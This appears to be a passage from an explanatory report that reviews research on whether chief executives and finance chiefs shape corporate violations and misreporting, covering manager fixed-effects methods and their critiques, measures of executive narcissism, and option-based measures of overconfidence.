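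The ratings are also flawed because they partly measure what companies choose to disclose. The accounting researcher Denny Kutter points to earlier work finding that companies with good ratings often do not "walk the talk". A better test would use records of what companies actually did and separate the leader's influence from the company's without relying on an inherited baseline.

### Following managers from one company to another

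Economists usually separate a manager's influence from the company's by following managers who change jobs. The best-known example is Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003), which covers about 600 large US companies between 1969 and 1999. It follows slightly more than 500 top managers, including chief executives, finance chiefs and heads of divisions, who had each worked for at least two of those companies, for three years or more at each.

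For each company policy, such as how much to borrow or how many businesses to buy, they fitted an equation of this form:

policy in a given year = company's usual level + effect of the year + effect of measured circumstances + manager's constant + remainder

The manager's constant is called the manager fixed effect. If a company pays unusually high dividends by its own standards while a certain finance chief works there, and her next employer does the same after she arrives, her fixed effect for dividends will be positive. If the next employer pays unusually low dividends instead, the two deviations cancel and her fixed effect will be close to zero. The method can't estimate a fixed effect for a manager who spends the whole period at one company, because it can't separate that person's influence from the company's own habits.

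On average, adding the managers' constants raised the adjusted share of variation the equation explained by more than four percentage points. The gain was 11 points for the number of acquisitions, 7 for dividends, 5 for return on assets and only 2 for borrowing. The differences between individual managers were large. A manager at the 75th percentile raised return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about the same amount.

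Because a manager might merely have been present during a burst of activity, Bertrand and Schoar checked whether a manager's departures from the norm at one company predicted the departures at the next, and found that they did. If a manager's first company borrowed one point more than usual, the second borrowed about half a point more than usual. They then ran a placebo test that treated each manager as having joined the second company three years before the real date. The relationship almost vanished, so policies seem to have changed only after the manager arrived.

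They did not claim that managers caused the changes, because companies do not hire executives at random. A company may pick someone whose record fits what the board already plans.

When Wernicke and colleagues applied this method to the KLD ratings, they found only 48 chief executives who had led two rated companies. Those 48 accounted for 6.8% of the variation in the ratings at 92 companies. Including the other chief executives at the same companies raised the figure to 15.3%. The 6.8% is their most conservative estimate, but it is also based on the fewest chief executives.

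### Federal violations

Kutter's (2022) doctoral dissertation at the University of Potsdam, *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, used similar methods to study actual breaches of law. The data came from Violation Tracker, a database of enforcement actions compiled by the US organization Good Jobs First. Kutter included penalties of at least $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2018 and excluded banks, insurers and utilities. This left 28,590 violations with $57.3 billion in penalties. Of the 2,305 companies in the sample, 772 had at least one violation, and in an average year about 23% of companies did.

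Most of these violations have little to do with fraud. Workplace safety offenses make up 69% of violations but only 5% of penalty dollars, and more than a quarter of all violations concern railroad safety. Financial offenses make up 2% of violations and 39% of penalty dollars. So a count of violations mainly measures how often inspectors found something unsafe, while the dollar total depends heavily on a few very large cases.

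Only some chief executives in the sample moved between companies, so Kutter used an extension of Bertrand and Schoar's method that also covers those who stayed, by comparing them with someone who led the same company and did move. Suppose that company A has 10 violations a year under Xavier and 12 under Yolanda, and that company B has 4 under Xavier and 4 under Walter. Because Xavier led both companies, the method attributes the difference of 6 violations a year in his record to the companies' circumstances. It then attributes 2 more violations a year to Yolanda than to Xavier, and the same number to Walter as to Xavier. In Kutter's data, 149 chief executives who moved allow estimates for another 477 who didn't, at 272 companies.

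Differences between chief executives were statistically significant for whether a company had any violation in a given year, how many it had, and how large the penalties were. Kutter reports that chief executives account for at least 55.79% of the explained variation in the number of violations. The equation as a whole explained 80.9% of the variation, so chief executives account for about 45% of all the variation in the number of violations. The same calculation gives about 37% for whether a company had any violation and 41% for the size of the penalties.

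Even 45% would be very high, more than three times what the stepwise method gives for profit, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In the example, everything the method infers about Walter depends on Xavier's record at company B. If Xavier had only 4 violations a year there because the agency was short of inspectors, and would normally have had 9, then the two companies' circumstances differ by only 1 violation a year. Walter, with 4, would then look better than Xavier by 5 violations a year. When one mover connects two companies, a mistake about that person shifts the estimates for all the other chief executives at one of them. With 149 movers connecting 272 companies, many such mistakes are possible, and the method counts them as differences between people.

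The method also can't distinguish a chief executive's influence from anything else that lasts about as long as their tenure. If a company buys several mines and is then fined for safety violations every year, the method attributes the fines to whoever is in charge. That may be fair if the chief executive decided to buy the mines, but we still can't tell whether another chief executive would have run them more safely.

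### Different offenses, different leaders?

Kutter concludes that chief executives matter more for non-financial offenses than for financial ones. The evidence is strongest for workplace safety and the environment. The equation explained 61% of the variation in whether a company had a workplace safety offense in a given year, or 48% after adjusting for the number of labels. The figures were 64% and 51% for environmental offenses, and 33% and 9% for financial offenses, so most of the apparent explanation for financial offenses came from having so many labels. When Kutter narrowed financial offenses to accounting fraud and other securities cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Justice Department, the chief executive effect was no longer statistically significant.

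However, these percentages describe the whole equation, including the effects of companies and years. A low figure shows that financial offenses are hard to predict, which is not surprising when there are only 547 of them. It doesn't show how much of the predictable part is due to chief executives, and Kutter does not report that split by type of offense. The conclusion may still be right. A chief executive who cuts the maintenance budget affects hundreds of sites that inspectors visit regularly, so any influence has many chances to show up in the records. Accounting fraud involves fewer people and usually stays hidden.

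If rule-breaking were a general habit of certain leaders, the same people should have high estimates for every kind of offense. Kutter tested this by ranking chief executives on each kind and correlating the ranks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For whether an offense occurred at all, the correlations were weak but positive between workplace safety and environmental offenses (0.24) and between workplace safety and employment offenses such as unpaid wages (0.18). Between workplace safety and financial offenses the correlation was −0.28, so leaders with worse safety records tended to have better financial ones. But an ordinary correlation, which uses the size of the estimates instead of their order, was +0.25 for the same pair. Because the sign depends on the formula, it is safer to conclude that a leader's record on either safety or financial offenses is little help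 in predicting the other.

Kutter also found that companies with more able managers tended to have more violations, though one might expect fewer, since able managers run things well and have reputations to lose. The measure of ability, taken from earlier accounting research, compares how much revenue a company gets from its resources with what others in its industry get, adjusts for things like size and market share, and attributes the remainder to the management. An increase in ability of one standard deviation (a typical step above average) was associated with a rise in the chance of a violation in a given year from 22.6% to 23.6%, with 1.2% more violations and 5% higher penalties. Among the 772 companies with at least one violation, the increases were 2.1% and 9.4%.

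The increase came entirely from non-financial offenses. Ability had no significant relationship with financial ones. A second measure of ability, based on how far the company's share price outperformed its industry, gave similar results, as did an analysis of chief executives who took over after their predecessor died, fell ill or retired voluntarily. Kutter's explanation is that an able manager has more profitable uses for money that would otherwise go to compliance, and may be better at keeping fines down.

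Another explanation is that the measure of ability partly picks up corner-cutting, so the finding may reflect lean companies more than talented people. The measure gives higher scores to companies that produce the same revenue at lower cost, and a company can lower its costs by training fewer people or repairing machines less often. Kutter measured ability a year before the violations, but a habit of skimping can last longer than that.

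### Finance chiefs and false accounts

In a companion study, Kutter and Katharina Weiß compared chief executives with chief financial officers. They studied financial misreporting from 1995 to 2016, using restatements (corrections to published accounts) and the Securities and Exchange Commission's accounting enforcement releases. Earlier researchers had disagreed about which executive matters more. Some argued that finance chiefs join in manipulation because the chief executive, who can have them replaced, pressures them. Others pointed out that finance chiefs have more opportunity to misreport because they choose the accounting treatments and run the reporting system.

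Kutter and Weiß mainly used Bertrand and Schoar's approach of following people who change companies. Adding a constant for each chief executive to the model raised the adjusted share of variation in misreporting that it explained by 3.6 percentage points, and adding one for each finance chief raised it by 9.4 points. Finance chiefs accounted for 43% of the explained variation and chief executives for 27%. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of finance chiefs raised the probability of misreporting by 23 percentage points, compared with 14 for chief executives.

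The difference was sharper for irregularities, the more serious misstatements that are presumably intentional. Once Kutter and Weiß accounted for the finance chief, the chief executive had no statistically significant effect, while the finance chief still did. The same move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of finance chiefs raised the probability of an irregularity by 2 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 1.5%.

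The study goes against the common assumption that the chief executive sets a company's standard of honesty. If finance chiefs only did what their chief executives told them to, their records shouldn't carry over to a new employer with a different chief executive. But the result for irregularities is weaker evidence than it may sound, because irregularities are rare and a real effect of chief executives could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Chief executives can also influence the accounts through whom they appoint. If a chief executive picks a pliable finance chief, this analysis will attribute the results to the finance chief.

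### Managers assigned at random

The estimates from moving managers all assume that a manager's constant captures something about the manager. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tested that assumption in *Revisiting managerial "style"*. They tried to repeat Bertrand and Schoar's study and got different, usually weaker, results. They then ran a placebo test, randomly assigning each manager's periods of employment to companies where the manager had never worked. The constants explained about as much in this scrambled data as in the real data. If they reflected the managers themselves, they should have explained much less.

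Someone who never worked at a company can still "explain" its policies statistically, because a single constant can partly fit unrelated numbers by chance. Suppose a researcher assigns an imaginary manager to five years at each of two companies. If the first company happens to borrow 4 points more than its norm in those years and the second 2 points more, a constant of +3 for the manager fits both fairly well. If the second company had instead borrowed 4 points less than its norm, the constant would be zero and explain nothing. Over many random pairings, one constant fitted to two unrelated departures from the norm accounts, on average, for half of their combined squared size.

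Adjusted R-squared removes only part of this false credit, because companies that borrow heavily one year usually do so the next. The same problem arose in the dispute over chief executives and profit, where luck carried over from year to year.

Jarosiewicz and Ross conclude that the apparent explanatory power of managers may be largely a statistical artifact, though they acknowledge that managers may have styles too complex to show up in financial figures. Their test leaves open whether managers matter, but it shows that an increase in explained variation is evidence that they do only if it is larger than random assignment would produce. Bertrand and Schoar's finding that a manager's record at one company predicts the record at the next is better evidence, because unrelated pairs of jobs should on average show no such link. However, the link could also arise because boards hire people for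 their records.

Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, a University of Mainz discussion paper, argues that the placebo test can mislead. He simulated data for 100 companies over 15 years and varied the share of managers who changed companies from 5% to 95%. When few managers moved, scrambling barely changed the explanatory power of managers, even though he had built real differences between them into the data.

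A manager who works at only one company has a label that covers a single block of years. When the test scrambles the labels and moves that block elsewhere, the label's estimate can match the average there, so it fits the wrong company about as well as the right one. Only managers who change companies test the method, because one estimate then has to fit two companies. If most labels belong to managers who stayed at one company, a researcher may see no change after scrambling and wrongly conclude that managers don't matter.

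Carow recommends that, after scrambling the real data, researchers do the same with a simulated outcome in which managers really differ, using the same companies, managers and job changes. The simulation shows how far explanatory power should fall in a dataset with that structure. A small fall in the real data is strong evidence against manager effects only if the simulated fall is large. He also argues that researchers have to run the test separately for every dataset and outcome, so a failed test for borrowing does not show whether managers affect safety violations.

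His objection carries less weight against Jarosiewicz and Ross's own result, because Bertrand and Schoar's method labels only managers who moved and so avoids the problem of too many of them staying put. The objection matters more for studies that also include managers who stayed, such as Kutter's, in which 149 of the 626 chief executives moved.

### Which estimates hold up

None of the conduct estimates has passed a test of this kind. Wernicke and colleagues report no random reassignment, and their main estimates rely on adjusted R-squared, which does not account for ratings that persist from year to year. Kutter reports no random reassignment for the federal violations. Kutter and Weiß list checks for pay incentives, handovers that the company did not choose and undetected misreporting, but not random reassignment.

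The 45% estimate for violations is the least reliable. It relies on a small number of executives who changed companies to separate the influence of executives from that of companies, and the same family of methods has found "effects" of managers at companies where they never worked. A scrambling test with Carow's added step would be a fair check, since Kutter's data include both executives who moved and executives who stayed.

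The 30% estimate for the conduct ratings is probably too high, for the same reason as the similar figure for profit. The stepwise estimate of 13% is more cautious, though some of it may also reflect lasting luck. Wernicke and colleagues did not run the stepwise method on concerns alone. If the effect were smaller for concerns by the same proportion as in their main analysis, it would be about 9%, but this is a rough guess.

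The ranking of finance chiefs above chief executives is a little more reliable than the estimated sizes of their effects, because lasting luck should inflate both estimates. The ranking could still be wrong, because Kutter and Weiß had to use different samples for the two jobs, and luck can inflate an estimate more when the sample has more labels for each year of data. Their study would also be the easiest to check by scrambling, since its main method uses only people who moved.

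The finding about ability does not depend on manager fixed effects. Kutter measured ability separately and then tested whether it was associated with violations, so Jarosiewicz and Ross's criticism does not directly apply. Whatever the measure captures, its association with violations is small but reasonably consistent across two definitions of ability and several samples. Knowing that a company's chief executive is one standard deviation abler than average would change an estimate of its chance of a violation next year by one percentage point.

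## Do narcissistic executives commit more fraud?

Kutter could estimate managers' ability from company accounts. Narcissism is harder to measure because researchers usually have to do it without a personality test. They have instead used executives' photographs, signatures, pay and interviews, and the opinions of employees. Studies using these substitutes have repeatedly found worse accounting and more lawsuits under executives who score high for narcissism, but it is less certain that the scores measure narcissism.

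### A trait that comes in degrees

Research on executives studies narcissism as a personality trait that everyone has to some degree. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) adopts an earlier definition of the trait as a tendency toward "a grandiose yet fragile sense of self and entitlement", a preoccupation with success and a demand for admiration. A score shows how an executive compares with other people on this trait. A high score doesn't mean that the executive has narcissistic personality disorder, a clinical diagnosis that by one estimate applies to about 6% of Americans.

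O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018), in *See You in Court*, distinguish vulnerable narcissists, who are anxious and have low self-esteem, from grandiose narcissists, who are assertive, outgoing and sure of their superiority. Grandiose narcissists are also willing to manipulate people, and they turn hostile when challenged. O'Reilly and colleagues study the grandiose form, which is also what most people seem to mean when they call a chief executive a narcissist. Grandiose narcissism overlaps with overconfidence, but an overconfident person overestimates their abilities or prospects and may not especially want admiration.

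On the standard questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, people pick the statement in each pair that describes them better. One pair is "I insist on getting the respect that is due me" and "I usually get the respect that I deserve". A version with 37 pairs gives a score from 0 to 37. In one experiment the average was 12.1 among 601 adults, most of them American. In a follow-up it was 13.6 among 97 people who ran mostly small and medium-sized German companies. Scores within each group varied by much more than this 1.5-point difference, which means many of the bosses scored below the average for the 601 adults.

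### Measuring it from a distance

The most common substitute for the questionnaire is an index that Chatterjee and Hambrick introduced in 2007, in a study of 111 chief executives of US computer hardware and software companies. Cragun, Olsen and Wright (2020), in *Making CEO narcissism research great*, found that 23 of 42 articles on narcissistic chief executives used the index in its original or a modified form.

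Chatterjee and Hambrick's index has five parts. The first scores the chief executive's photograph in the annual report: 1 point for no picture, 2 for a picture with other executives, 3 for a picture alone that fills less than half a page, and 4 for a larger one. The second and third count how often press releases name the chief executive and how often the chief executive uses words like "I" and "me" in interviews. The last two compare the chief executive's pay with that of the second-best-paid executive, one for cash and the other for shares, options and other non-cash pay. The index puts all five on a common scale and averages them. Chief executives with higher scores made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results were more extreme.

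This index is popular because anyone can build it from public documents. But chief executives only partly control what it counts. The publicity department may choose the photograph, and a committee of the board sets the pay. If a board desperate to keep its chief executive pays that person four times as much as the next-highest-paid executive, the pay gap raises the chief executive's narcissism score.

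Most later researchers dropped the count of pronouns because it agreed poorly with the other parts of the narcissism measure and because interviews became more formal after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. Carey and colleagues (2015) also found almost no correlation (0.01) between people's use of personal pronouns and their narcissism scores.

In 2011, Rijsenbilt instead combined 15 indicators into one score. Besides the photograph, it includes news coverage, awards, the length of the chief executive's entry in *Who's Who*, private use of the company jet, five measures of pay, the number of job titles, whether the chief executive also chairs the board, how much company rules limit shareholders' power, and the number and value of acquisitions.

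Charles Ham, Nicholas Seybert and their co-authors measured narcissism from something executives produce themselves, their signatures. *Narcissism, Big Signatures and the CFO* (2015), from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, describes how they drew a rectangle around each signature on notarized filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and calculated its area per letter. In laboratory tests, people with larger signatures tended to score higher on a short version of the narcissism questionnaire. When the researchers sorted participants into quarters by each measure, 39% landed in the same quarter both times, compared with 25% expected by chance. The relationship is real, but signature size still puts most people in the wrong quarter. To the researchers' surprise, signature size was related only to the more harmful side of narcissism, such as exploiting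 others.

Other researchers have people rate the executive's personality. O'Reilly and colleagues had employees rate their own chief executives. Trained raters can also fill in a personality scale after watching video of interviews. These ratings seem closer to what we mean by personality than the size of a photograph, but raters may be influenced by what they already know. An employee whose company is in the news for a bad lawsuit might well rate the boss as more arrogant than before.

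### Do the measures agree?

If two methods both measure narcissism, a person who scores high on one should usually score high on the other, and the correlation between them should be close to 1. Researchers have compared the Chatterjee and Hambrick index, often with some parts left out or changed, with several other measures:

| Compared with the index | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by psychologists who watched interviews | 24 chief executives | 0.84 |
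| Ratings by security analysts | 39 chief executives | 0.82 |
| Rijsenbilt's 15-part score | 436 chief executives | 0.53 |
| Another team's ratings from video | Chief executives | 0.40 |
| Questionnaire, in a simulation | 601 adults | 0.26 |
| Questionnaire, in a simulation | 97 heads of German companies | 0.15 |

The highest figures come from the smallest groups. The analysts were given a very short definition of narcissism and rated each person once on a four-point scale. They probably also knew which executives were famous and highly paid. Fame and pay make up much of the index, so the analysts' ratings could have matched it even if they knew little about anyone's character. The 0.53 figure is partly automatic, because both scores include the photograph and the pay gap.

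For the simulation, researchers asked people to imagine running one of the largest US companies for three years. Participants chose a photograph for the annual report, set their own pay and their deputy's, and decided whether press releases should quote them. The researchers built the index from these choices and compared it with the questionnaire. The correlation was 0.26, which means the two measures share only about 7% of their variation. Playing a chief executive online is very different from being one, so the true figure for heads of large companies could be higher. But the index did no better among people who really ran companies, where the correlation was 0.15 and could easily be due to chance.

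The parts of the index also barely agreed with one another. Statisticians measure this kind of agreement with Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

k is the number of parts and r is the average correlation between any two parts. In the simulation with 601 people, three parts with an average correlation of 0.063 gave an alpha of 0.17. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Chatterjee and Hambrick reported 0.75 for their five parts, which implies an average correlation of about 0.38. Later users have struggled to match this. A review of 43 studies with 14,956 chief executives found that only six studies, covering 791 executives, reported an alpha that met the usual standard. The reviewer then followed the original procedure on three new samples of chief executives and got unacceptable results.

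An index with a low alpha may still be useful, because one vain person may care about pay and another about photographs. But a middling score could describe someone who is vain about one thing or slightly vain about everything, and these people may behave quite differently.

The index also changed with company results, which a measure of a stable trait shouldn't do. Participants in the online simulation gave themselves more prominence and pay after a good year, but the German company heads did so after a bad one. Both shifts were small, and because they went in opposite directions, it is hard to say which way success would bias the index for real chief executives.

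A poor measure usually makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose narcissism correlates at 0.3 with misreporting, and an index correlates at 0.26 with narcissism and has no other connection to misreporting. The index should then correlate with misreporting at only 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.08, which takes a large sample to detect. A strong link between such an index and misreporting may well come from something else the index reflects, such as the chief executive's power over the board.

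A meta-analysis by Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová of 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 found that the link between executive narcissism and company performance depends on how narcissism is measured. The link was often weak or even negative when executives answered questionnaires about themselves, and positive but small when other people rated them. Signature size and the index gave mixed results, and the researchers think these measures may reflect something other than narcissism. A single pooled figure would therefore average measures of different things.

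Studies of narcissistic chief executives in the 2007 financial crisis reached conflicting results. Patel and Cooper found that manufacturers led by narcissists suffered more in the crisis and recovered better afterwards. Buyl and colleagues found that banks led by narcissists did worse afterwards. The two studies covered different industries, but they also measured narcissism differently, because Buyl and colleagues dropped pay from their measure after finding that it didn't agree with the other components.

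Companies could get around the lack of access by testing candidates themselves. *When Narcissism is a CEOs Kryponite*, from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University, suggests that boards consider mandatory personality assessments for senior executives. But candidates have reason to hide their narcissism. In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, Pauknerová advises against relying on simple personality tests and recommends combining several methods.

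### Fraud and false accounts

Rijsenbilt and Commandeur (2013), one of the studies that O'Reilly and colleagues cite on fraud, used the 15-part score to rate chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1992 to 2008. The study excluded anyone with three years or less in the job and counted a company as fraudulent if it appeared in the Securities and Exchange Commission's accounting enforcement releases. Higher scores were associated with more fraud.

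This result is what one would expect if narcissism encourages fraud, but it is hard to interpret because several of the score's 15 parts describe the company's governance as much as the chief executive. Suppose personality has no effect on fraud, and that 4% of companies with weak boards commit it, compared with 2% of companies with strong boards. Weak boards also tend to pay their chief executives more and let them chair the board, which raises the score, so perhaps 80% of high scorers have weak boards, compared with 20% of low scorers. The fraud rate would then be 3.6% among high scorers and 2.4% among low scorers, a 50% difference that has nothing to do with personality. News coverage also counts toward the score, so closer scrutiny of famous executives could add to the difference.

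Other researchers used the same score to study a milder kind of manipulation. A company's reported profit differs from the cash it takes in, partly because accountants must estimate amounts such as how many customers will never pay their bills. The resulting adjustments are called accruals, and managers can use them to shift profit from one year to another, often legally. The researchers predicted each company's accruals from factors such as its sales growth and equipment, and treated any difference between the actual and predicted amounts as the managers' choice.

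The sample covered 1,126 chief executives at 671 S&P 500 companies from 1992 to 2012. Narcissism scores had no significant relationship with unexplained accruals across the whole range. But unexplained accruals averaged 21% of company assets under the highest-scoring tenth of chief executives, against 15% under the rest. The gap was 5.6 percentage points after adjusting for other differences between the companies.

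Much of that gap may come from acquisitions, which distort this way of calculating accruals and also raise the narcissism score. The researchers repeated the analysis with cash-flow figures, which don't have this problem. The gap for the highest-scoring tenth remained, but it fell from about 37% of the average to 15% (0.45 percentage points on an average of 3%). They also found that no single part of the score, such as pay or acquisitions, consistently produced the result by itself. That makes a purely mechanical explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a weak board as the cause, since a weak board could raise many parts of the score a little.

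The best evidence concerns finance chiefs. *CFO Narcissism and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ham, Lang and colleagues, 2017) used signature size as a measure of narcissism in more than 500 of them. Companies whose finance chiefs had larger signatures manipulated their earnings more and were slower to report losses. They also had weaker internal controls, the checks that catch errors and theft in a company's books, and were more likely to have to correct their published accounts.

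The signature measure leaves out pay, publicity, job titles and shareholder rights, so it avoids most of the problems with the 15-part score. Ham and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the same company before and after a change of finance chief, which rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation. The pattern also held when they controlled for the finance chief's overconfidence and the chief executive's narcissism. In their experiments, more narcissistic participants misreported more, and signature size predicted misreporting because it was correlated with narcissism.

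The study still can't show that hiring a finance chief with a big signature causes bad accounting, because a board that wants flattering accounts may choose someone it expects to provide them. Some accounts are also corrected because of honest mistakes. But the result fits Kutter and Weiß's finding, which didn't rely on measuring personality, that finance chiefs account for more of the differences in misreporting than chief executives do. Research that looks only at the chief executive's narcissism may therefore overlook the executive who matters more.

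Three of the four researchers also measured the signatures of chief executives of S&P 500 companies. Companies whose chief executives had larger signatures spent more than expected on research and acquisitions, but not on capital equipment. These companies earned lower profits and less cash, yet paid their chief executives more. None of this breaks any rule, but it suggests that such leaders prefer spending that attracts attention, and the lower profits might later give them a reason to misreport.

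### Lawsuits and scandals

O'Reilly and colleagues used a confidential survey of employees at 32 large technology companies to study litigation, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018). They found that companies whose employees rated the chief executive as more narcissistic were involved in more lawsuits, and that those lawsuits lasted longer.

A lawsuit is only an accusation, and large technology companies often sue each other over patents. Jennifer Chatman, one of the researchers, told CNN (2018) that the suits under narcissistic chief executives usually concerned basic business practices, such as accounting irregularities or patent infringement, and not headline-grabbing scandals. A chief executive who refuses to settle will also have longer lawsuits, even if the company did nothing wrong. The sample was only thirty-two companies, so two or three that were constantly in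 court could greatly affect the result.

Van Scotter and Roglio (2018), in *CEO Bright and Dark Personality*, studied 259 chief executives, some of whom had been through well-publicized scandals. Teams of trained raters watched videos and scored each executive on five broad personality traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness. The researchers also calculated how closely each profile resembled the typical profile of various personality disorders, though a close resemblance is not a diagnosis. They then tested whether the scores predicted ethical misconduct, fraud, excessive risk-taking and sexual misconduct.

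The results gave the hypotheses only "some support", and the links that did appear need some caution. Raters who recognized a chief executive from a scandal might have seen dishonesty in the person's face. The sample was also limited by design to well-publicized scandals, so the results are weak evidence about executives whose misconduct attracted little attention.

### Praise, entitlement and advice

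Narcissism could lead to fraud because someone who craves admiration has an extra reason to inflate profit, the most public measure of a chief executive's success. The research on accruals supports this only partly, because the highest-scoring chief executives also made larger adjustments that reduced profit. The researchers had predicted this, since lowering profit this year leaves more to report later, and a new chief executive can blame the bad year on the last one. They found some evidence of larger downward adjustments when a highly narcissistic chief executive took over from a less narcissistic one. But a theory that predicts both inflated and deflated profits is hard to disprove, and a company going through rapid change might make large adjustments in both directions under any leader.

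Wanting praise can also encourage good conduct. Board Agenda's *Companies with narcissistic CEOs have lower share prices but better governance* (2021) describes research in which companies with narcissistic chief executives had worse share returns but better environmental, social and governance ratings. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the leaders believed in these causes. Leaders who want admiration may well do whatever good others will notice and neglect the rest, for example by funding a solar farm while skimping on replacing worn brakes.

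Entitlement is a second way narcissism might lead to fraud, since people who feel that ordinary rules are for others may take what they think they deserve. In an experiment by Campbell and colleagues (2005), reviewed by O'Reilly and colleagues, participants shared a limited resource, and the more narcissistic ones were readier to take a quick gain that would eventually leave others worse off. The link between signature size and exploiting others is consistent with this explanation, as are Ham and colleagues' experiments on misreporting. But some participants in that research were MBA students, who faced far smaller penalties than a finance chief would.

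In two experiments on legal disputes, O'Reilly and colleagues found that when deciding whether to settle, more narcissistic participants paid less attention to objective estimates of the financial and reputational damage a lawsuit might do, even when they might suffer a personal loss. They were also less willing to take expert advice and more willing to do legally questionable things that could lead to a lawsuit. Earlier experiments had found that narcissists know about the risks they run but expect larger rewards. If the same is true of executives, a lawyer who explains the danger more clearly may not change their minds.

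Christopher Tuggle and colleagues looked for something similar in transcripts of real board meetings, covering 88 listed companies and 197 chief executives over two decades, according to Fortune (2024). Strategic Management Society's *Understanding how CEO narcissism can shape risk taking* explains that narcissistic chief executives steered directors toward discussing risks in a positive tone, which allowed them to put more resources into risky strategies. This would weaken one of the main checks on a chief executive, because directors who hear mainly about a plan's benefits are less likely to question it. But taking business risks is legal. The study also shares a weakness of the index, because the researchers judged narcissism partly by the prominence of the chief executive's name.

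The experiments measure narcissism fairly well, but mostly in people who don't run large companies. The company studies use data on real executives and real accounts, but their measures of narcissism are doubtful. None of this research combines chief executives' own questionnaire answers with records of their companies' fraud, so the explanation for the link is plausible but unproven.

### Accounts and lawsuits, but seldom safety

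Most of this evidence concerns financial reporting and litigation. O'Reilly and colleagues also cite research linking narcissistic chief executives to aggressive tax avoidance, and a 2025 article by Cheng Jiang and colleagues in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* examines opportunistic insider trading. Kashmiri and colleagues (2017) looked beyond financial matters and studied whether narcissistic chief executives' companies have more crises over harmful products. None of the main studies here counts violations of workplace safety, pollution or employment law.

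*CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) combined 420 studies of a wide range of chief executives' characteristics. Most of the characteristics were significantly linked to responsible conduct, but their links to irresponsible conduct were less consistent. The analysis isn't specific to narcissism, and irresponsible conduct need not be illegal. Still, it suggests that looking for the opposite of the traits found in leaders of responsible companies isn't a reliable way to identify leaders of irresponsible ones.

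The evidence linking narcissism to misreporting is strongest for finance chiefs, and it does not show that narcissism also makes workplaces less safe. In Kutter's data on federal violations, a chief executive's record on financial offenses did little to predict the same person's record on workplace safety. Narcissism could still affect safety, for example if a leader ignores engineers the way O'Reilly and colleagues' participants ignored legal experts.

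## Do overconfident chief executives misreport more often?

A chief executive who does not crave admiration can still publish false figures because they believe the company is doing better than it is. Overconfidence can mean expecting better results than the evidence supports, such as forecasting a profit of $100 million when $80 million is realistic. It can also mean being too sure of an estimate, such as insisting that profit will fall between $78 million and $82 million when anything from $50 million to $110 million is plausible. Most research on company leaders concerns the first kind.

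Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, note that some writers treat narcissism as extreme overconfidence with self-love added, and some researchers use the same measures for both traits.

### Betting on one's own company

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) introduced the usual measure of overconfidence, which relies on what chief executives do with their own money. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price), typically within ten years of receiving the option. Executives usually have to wait up to four years before they can use all of a grant. Suppose the strike price is $100 and the share now trades at $140. The executive can buy at $100, sell at $140 and keep the $40, so the option is 40% "in the money". Waiting might bring a bigger gain, but the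 executive could also lose the $40.

An outside investor might reasonably take that gamble with a small part of their savings. A chief executive's salary, reputation and wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious one should take the money and invest it elsewhere. Someone who keeps holding probably expects the share price to rise a good deal. Malmendier and Tate (*Behavioral CEOs*, 2015) count chief executives as overconfident if they ever held such options into the final year before expiry and the options were at least 40% in the money when that year began.

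By this measure, about 20% of chief executives at large US companies were overconfident between 1980 and 1994, and around 40% were in later data. Companies granted far more options in the late 1990s, which gave executives more chances to be classified as overconfident, so the increase may reflect little change in their psychology.

Many researchers use a rougher version because the main US pay database did not list the terms of individual grants before 2006. They estimate how far a chief executive's options are in the money on average:

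average value per option ÷ (share price − average value per option)

If the share price is $170 and the options are worth $70 each, the average strike price is about $100 and the ratio of option value to strike price is 0.70. One common rule classifies a chief executive as overconfident from the first time this ratio reaches 0.67, as long as it reaches that level at least twice.

### Other reasons to hold on

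Good news that investors haven't heard doesn't seem to explain why these executives held their options, because on average they did no better than if they had exercised the options and invested the money in the S&P 500. Taxes also can't easily explain why some executives hold and others sell. Holding postpones the income tax usually owed on the gain from exercising an ordinary option, but most US chief executives face similar tax rules.

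Holding options can also be a signal, because a chief executive who keeps a large stake may reassure investors. An executive who is hiding bad news has good reason to send that signal, although holding on would be expensive if the share price then collapsed. Other executives may like risk, and might both keep their options and misstate their accounts without misjudging the odds of either. Malmendier and Tate concluded that the alternatives to overconfidence either don't explain who holds on to options or don't predict the same company policies. Those policies were mainly investment, mergers and financing, so the conclusion may not carry over to false accounts.

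Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option measure with detailed personality assessments of chief executives. Executives who held their options tended to have characteristics associated with overconfidence, but also characteristics associated with lower ability. Kutter found no significant relationship between ability and financial offenses, so lower ability may not explain a link between holding options and misreporting, though he measured ability very differently.

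Researchers have also tried measures that don't involve options. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, counted newspaper reports from 2000 to 2006 that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" and subtracted those that used words like "not confident". But a journalist may call someone confident because the company is doing well or has a good publicity department. The researchers also classified chief executives as overconfident if they bought their own company's shares and lost money over the next 180 days. The correlation between this measure and the option measure was 0.002. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the two capture different aspects of behavior, but it may be that one of them has little to do with overconfidence.

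Malmendier and Tate also describe measuring overconfidence by the share of a company's voluntary profit forecasts that turn out to be too high. This seems closer to what we mean by overconfidence, and it correlates with the option measures, but an executive can also inflate a forecast on purpose.

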